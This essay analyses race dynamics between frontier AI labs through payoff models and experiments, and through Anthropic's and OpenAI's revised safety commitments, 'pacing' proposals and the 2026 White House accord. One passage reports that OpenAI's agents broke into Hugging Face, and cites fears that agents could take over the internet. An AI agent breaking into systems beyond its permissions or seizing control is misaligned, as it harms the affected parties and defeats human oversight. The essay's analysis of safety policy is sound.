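Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. The numbers here are arbitrary and only illustrative. If both labs move at the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning, but if only one is fast, it wins 80% of the time. A disaster leaves both with nothing. If both are careful and the risk of disaster is 5%, each can expect 95% of 50, or 47.5. The table gives one lab's expected payoff in each case, first if speed is moderately dangerous and then if it is extremely dangerous.

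| This lab | Its rival | Moderate danger: risk of disaster | Payoff | Extreme danger: risk of disaster | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 5% | 47.5 | 5% | 47.5 |
| fast | careful | 15% | 68 | 50% | 40 |
| careful | fast | 15% | 17 | 50% | 10 |
| fast | fast | 25% | 37.5 | 90% | 5 |

When the danger is moderate, a lab does better by speeding up whatever its rival does. It gets 68 instead of 47.5 if the rival is careful, and 37.5 instead of 17 if the rival speeds up. So both labs speed up and get 37.5 each, ten less than if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Amodei has described. Each lab can sincerely put the chance of disaster at 25% and speed up anyway, so an executive could sign the 2023 statement on extinction and keep racing without contradiction.

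When the danger is extreme, a lab does better by being careful whatever its rival does, since 47.5 is more than 40 and 10 is more than 5. So competition alone does not lock labs into a race. The outcome also depends on how dangerous speed is and whether the labs know it. A lab that mistakes extreme danger for moderate danger will speed up against its own interest.

The example also assumes that a lab gains nothing from a rival's safe victory. If each lab valued a rival's safe victory at 70, being careful would be slightly better even at moderate danger. Distrust between labs, such as OpenAI's initial distrust of Google, can therefore create a race that the technology alone would not.

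Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied the same problem more generally in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016). In their model, several teams each decide how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. Disaster can become more likely when there are more teams, or when each team minds more about a rival winning. Both effects are greater when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger can also rise as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that cutting a little safety could put it in front.

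### What people did in a laboratory race

Models of this kind assume that people work out their best strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited participants online, put them in pairs and told each one to act as a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

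In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

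Before the experiment, the researchers had registered a prediction that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%. They found no significant difference. They had also expected people's general appetite for risk to predict their choices, and it did not. (They added the 10% group later.)

Their other findings come from patterns they looked for afterwards, which are more likely to be flukes. The clearest was that players imitated their opponents. In the fullest versions of the analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After rounds where both players chose Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another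 (p = 0.113).

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would have played without one. The penalties also differ from those in real life. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), who had AI models play the same game, note in *Humans Are More Diverse* that a loser keeps all earlier earnings, however recklessly they played. A winner's setback in the game hurts nobody else, whereas an AI disaster could hurt millions of people who had no part in the race. A lab that ignored those people would have less reason to be careful than the players did. On the other hand, labs have regulators, reputations and staff who may quit, which could make them more careful.

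Fernández Domingos and Han recommend more transparency, so that a company need not act unsafely just because it suspects its rivals do. This need not conflict with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who were concerned with information about capabilities. Labs might do best to show one another their safety measures and keep quiet about how far ahead they are. In practice, they tend to advertise benchmark scores and keep many details of their safeguards private.

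### OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI has never publicly invoked this promise, and can always avoid doing so, because it decides whether a rival's values and chances are good enough.

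In April 2025, OpenAI added an escape clause to its Preparedness Framework, allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These are real restrictions, but OpenAI would again judge for itself whether it had met them.

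Anthropic had made the strongest promise. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk that required a set of safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training more capable models and would not release them. But from October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic had therefore made its safety requirements depend on competitors before OpenAI did.

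The promise never forced Anthropic to pause. In May 2025 it introduced the next level of safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, and later reported that the cost had been reasonable. But eight days before introducing them, it had narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic said the biological danger came mostly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that theft by a few employees would add little to it. That may be right, but the promise does not bind Anthropic tightly if the company can change it just before a deadline.

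On 24 February 2026 Anthropic entirely dropped the promise to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training, and that it had not made sense to make "unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

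Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) cited the limits of its tests, which often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, making it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Some of the safeguards it had envisaged might also be impossible for one company to put in place. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably depend on help from national security agencies. If Anthropic had kept both its promise and that security requirement, it might have had to stop indefinitely even with no competitors.

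Some of Anthropic's commitments still depend on competitors' behaviour, and Appendix A of the new policy lists the conditions under which they apply. The first two conditions concern "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic's initial test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

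| Condition | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and release as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay development and release until it can |
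| Anthropic has "strong evidence" that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower effort or cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

Anthropic thus commits to delay if it is far ahead or if every serious rival is careful. The table does not cover the case that people worried about a race fear most, a careless rival close behind. In the two-lab illustration, a lab with Anthropic's policy is willing to be careful if the other is, but assumes the other is fast until it sees strong evidence otherwise. If every lab adopted that policy and none could verify the others' safeguards, all of them would be fast.

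### A race to the top?

Anthropic has long argued that competition can also improve safety, through what it calls a "race to the top". In its view, a careful lab at the frontier can show that safeguards are practical, and customers, employees and governments will then expect them from every lab. This strategy requires Anthropic to stay competitive, since rivals have little reason to copy a company that is falling behind.

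When Anthropic reviewed this theory in February 2026, it found evidence for and against it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first RSP. Some companies had introduced filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union had begun to require published safety frameworks. But the danger thresholds had not produced the agreement about risk that Anthropic had hoped for, and government action had been slow. Discussions of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level", and policy had shifted towards competitiveness.

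Anthropic may be claiming too much credit for the successes. Britain asked the leading labs to publish safety policies before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind had another reason to write theirs. The practices that spread were also relatively easy to adopt, because a company can publish a framework or filter dangerous requests without falling behind in the race. No rival made a lasting version of the promise to pause, which could put a company behind. The third condition in Appendix A has the same limit, because it covers only improvements that burden Anthropic no more than they burden its competitor. So the race to the top is real, but it has not yet made any company accept a long delay.

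### Were the labs really unable to stop?

Semafor reported in February 2026 that Amodei and Hassabis had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down on its own without regulation. They risked nothing by saying this. Anthropic's change of policy is better evidence than an interview that the company felt competitive pressure, because it gave up a promise that had set it apart from its rivals and must have known critics would hold that against it.

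The change still does not prove that a lone pause would fail, since by Anthropic's own account nobody had tried one while careless rivals raced ahead. Critics can also reply that a promise to stop only matters when stopping is hard, and that Anthropic abandoned this one before it had to give up much. Some safety advocates also blame Anthropic for part of the pressure it describes. Amodei and several other founders worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, then started another company that builds frontier models. If Anthropic's presence makes rivals hurry, the value of its safety research at the frontier has to be weighed against the time everyone loses. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that talk of a race may push China into one it has not yet joined.

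Anthropic's best defence is that the alternative was worse. It could have kept the promise and quietly defined the higher levels of safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it says it considered this contrary to the spirit of the policy. Instead it admitted what it would not do alone and committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. This makes the company more honest about the risks it takes without requiring it to take fewer.

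Anthropic could still choose to pause after dropping the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, added that the company would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where Appendix A did not require a pause. Anthropic described this as a clarification. In the November essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

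## September to December 2026: lab leaders call for a slower pace

Anthropic's delay came after Amodei changed his mind about slowing down. In 2023 he had seen little point in it, because he thought models were so limited that using them to study how to control dangerous AI would be like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On 12 September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that labs now had to improve their models more slowly. He calls this "pacing", which means continuing development slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

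Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was doing more of the work of building its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

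His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside safety assessors, called embedded evaluators, ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
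3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei expected the third step to be hardest. He thought governments might agree to ban obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He expected joint testing before release to be more difficult, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

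### The replies

Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk, who had also signed the 2023 pause letter, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis wrote that the details needed working through but that the direction was correct.

None of them named a speed, a date or a way to measure progress. Altman later said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and other safety measures have significant costs. Outsiders can't check that, since they don't know how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone. Altman made one promise they can check, to admit embedded evaluators to OpenAI as well.

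Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

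*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raised a related doubt, that a general slowdown can preserve a leader's advantage. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. But the demand also came from employees of frontier AI companies, 1,386 of whom had signed a letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

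### When would two rivals slow down?

Sacks's challenge makes sense only if a company that sincerely wants to slow down can do so alone without serious harm to its business. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without any law requiring it.

In their model, each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate *g*, which is slower than racing. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and may become more likely the further above it the firm gets. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink with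 its rival's, at a lower rate β. Pacing means that both firms advance at speed *g*, the same rate as the safety threshold.

If both race instead, each speeds up by 1 − *g*, and profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). Each firm weighs this gain against the hazard, the rate at which racing brings disaster. Where the hazard changes with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an equivalent constant rate. If the hazard is smaller than the gain, both firms are better off racing, even against each other, so lasting cooperation at the safety threshold breaks down.

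A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses more, (1 − *g*)α, because only its own progress slows. If the hazard exceeds this loss, a firm in the lead does better to slow down for a while, whatever its rival does. When the hazard is between these two values, each firm will slow down if it expects the other to slow down in response, and race if it expects the other to race regardless.

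One of their examples sets α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, which gives these ranges:

| Hazard | Stable outcomes in the model |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | both race |
| 0.5 to 1 | both pace, or both race |
| above 1 | both pace |

If the hazard is a constant 0.9 and the discount rate is the one from the same example, each firm's future profits are worth 0.40 if both pace and about 0.34 if both race, in units of its starting profit rate. Both would rather pace, but they can still get stuck racing. Public endorsements like those of 12 September could help in this middle range by changing what each firm expects of the other, but they would not help in the low range.

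Cooperation also requires each firm to see what the other is doing, but labs have models internally before they release them. If a firm's progress becomes visible only after a delay, the firm can secretly race during that time and build a lasting lead before its rival can respond. At a hazard between 0.5 and 1, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above, the limit is about 0.6 units of time. Pacing can last regardless of the delay if the hazard is above 1, but it fails with any delay if the hazard is below 0.5.

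Fudenberg and Koh conclude that embedded evaluators could make pacing easier by revealing internal progress sooner. This works only if the evaluators are allowed to tell rivals, or someone rivals trust, what they have seen. An evaluator bound to secrecy could still make a lab safer but would not reassure the lab's competitors.

The model has only two firms, both of which know the true hazard, and safety research advances at the same rate whatever they do. In reality, lab leaders disagree about the danger, and one who underestimates it will race when pacing would be more profitable. The model also leaves out any concern executives may have about harm to people outside their companies, which would make pacing easier to sustain.

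### How much difference would a common rule make?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar problem. It covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability would fall to 6%.

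The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk starts at 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. The rule is also much stricter than anything Amodei has proposed. It cuts the share of computing power that labs use to make models more capable from 50% to 0.06%, which is close to a halt.

Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Gan's result for a rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months is therefore more relevant to current proposals. Gan finds that such a rule reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

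If only one of the three labs adopts the strict rule, its rivals slow down only partly and the risk falls to 57%. That drop is just 27% as large as the one from binding all three. The risk also rises with the number of racing labs, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. So a slowdown that Meta refused to join could lose much of its effect.

Gan finds that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not last, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it sometimes would. The main reason for the difference is that each lab in Gan's model chooses one research share for the whole period, so it cannot punish a rival for breaking its word. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and can start racing again. Real labs can also change course, but they cannot now see much of what their rivals are doing.

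### The antitrust obstacle

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and a pact to delay better products could count as one. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned in June that the law might prevent a coordinated pause even if the labs could verify it.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, or for legislation, before working on safety. That is true of anything a lab can do by itself, such as testing for longer or admitting evaluators. It does not help labs agree on a shared speed limit, the step with the greatest legal risk.

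Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse and proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Gan pointed out that Justice Department guidance already calls for weighing the competitive effects of qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting, and suggested distinguishing standards for pacing research from agreements on prices or output. Congress could also set the limits itself, in which case the labs would not need to agree on anything.

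### The White House accord

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment
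- an internal team that checks that these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results and makes sure the company fixes problems

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

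The accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, which helps explain why Zuckerberg could sign it two weeks after rejecting a coordinated slowdown. In Gan's model, audits of this kind reduce the danger if they lead labs to do more safety work, but labs respond by racing faster. In the model, raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The accord is evidence that rivals can agree on safety procedures, but it leaves open whether they can agree to slow down.

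### What the labs did

Anthropic has done the most to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but described several steps that Anthropic had taken alone. It had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January and would wait longer if necessary. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and other projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

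Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei sees this wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Researchers can presumably keep using the previous model during those two weeks, so the wait will set them back by less than 14 days.

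Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure, Anthropic has given up a meaningful part of any lead it had. The effect on the whole field is probably much smaller. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given capability level are developed anywhere in a country or in the world. By that definition, one lab's delay changes little if a rival close behind carries on and reaches the same level.

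The pause in releases could even make cooperation harder. It protects the public from misuse, but if Anthropic keeps improving unreleased models, its rivals will know less about its progress. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests this would make them more likely to race, unless embedded evaluators can report what they see. Anthropic says it has begun working with such evaluators.

The other labs have changed less, as far as is publicly known. OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators and postponed its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and on the day of the White House accord it launched products designed to make AI more capable and independent. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI signed the accord. None of the four is known to have matched Anthropic's training delay.

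These responses are a fair test of the race to the top. Amodei says it works partly through hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then take more interest in that practice. OpenAI's quick promise on evaluators suggests that safety practices can spread. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top, and so draws its rivals into both races. This is worthwhile only if the practices that spread are good enough to make up for the extra speed, and he thinks Anthropic's own practices are still "woefully inadequate".

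Anthropic has at least met Sacks's challenge by slowing one part of its work without a law or an agreement. The timing was awkward, because the delay came less than two weeks after a record share offering that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and new shareholders may be less patient than a private company's founders. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, had told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". One company's decision to wait six weeks is not predictable and does not bind other companies.

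### Public pressure

The executives endorsed a slower pace amid public alarm. Berkowitz described people in September as panicked about doom scenarios and said data centres were unpopular. With midterm elections 51 days away, members of Congress were pressing House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

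Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If that was the motive, the endorsements are weaker evidence that the labs would keep to a slower pace once the pressure eased. But the same pressure could produce a law, which would bind every American lab whether or not it wanted to slow down.
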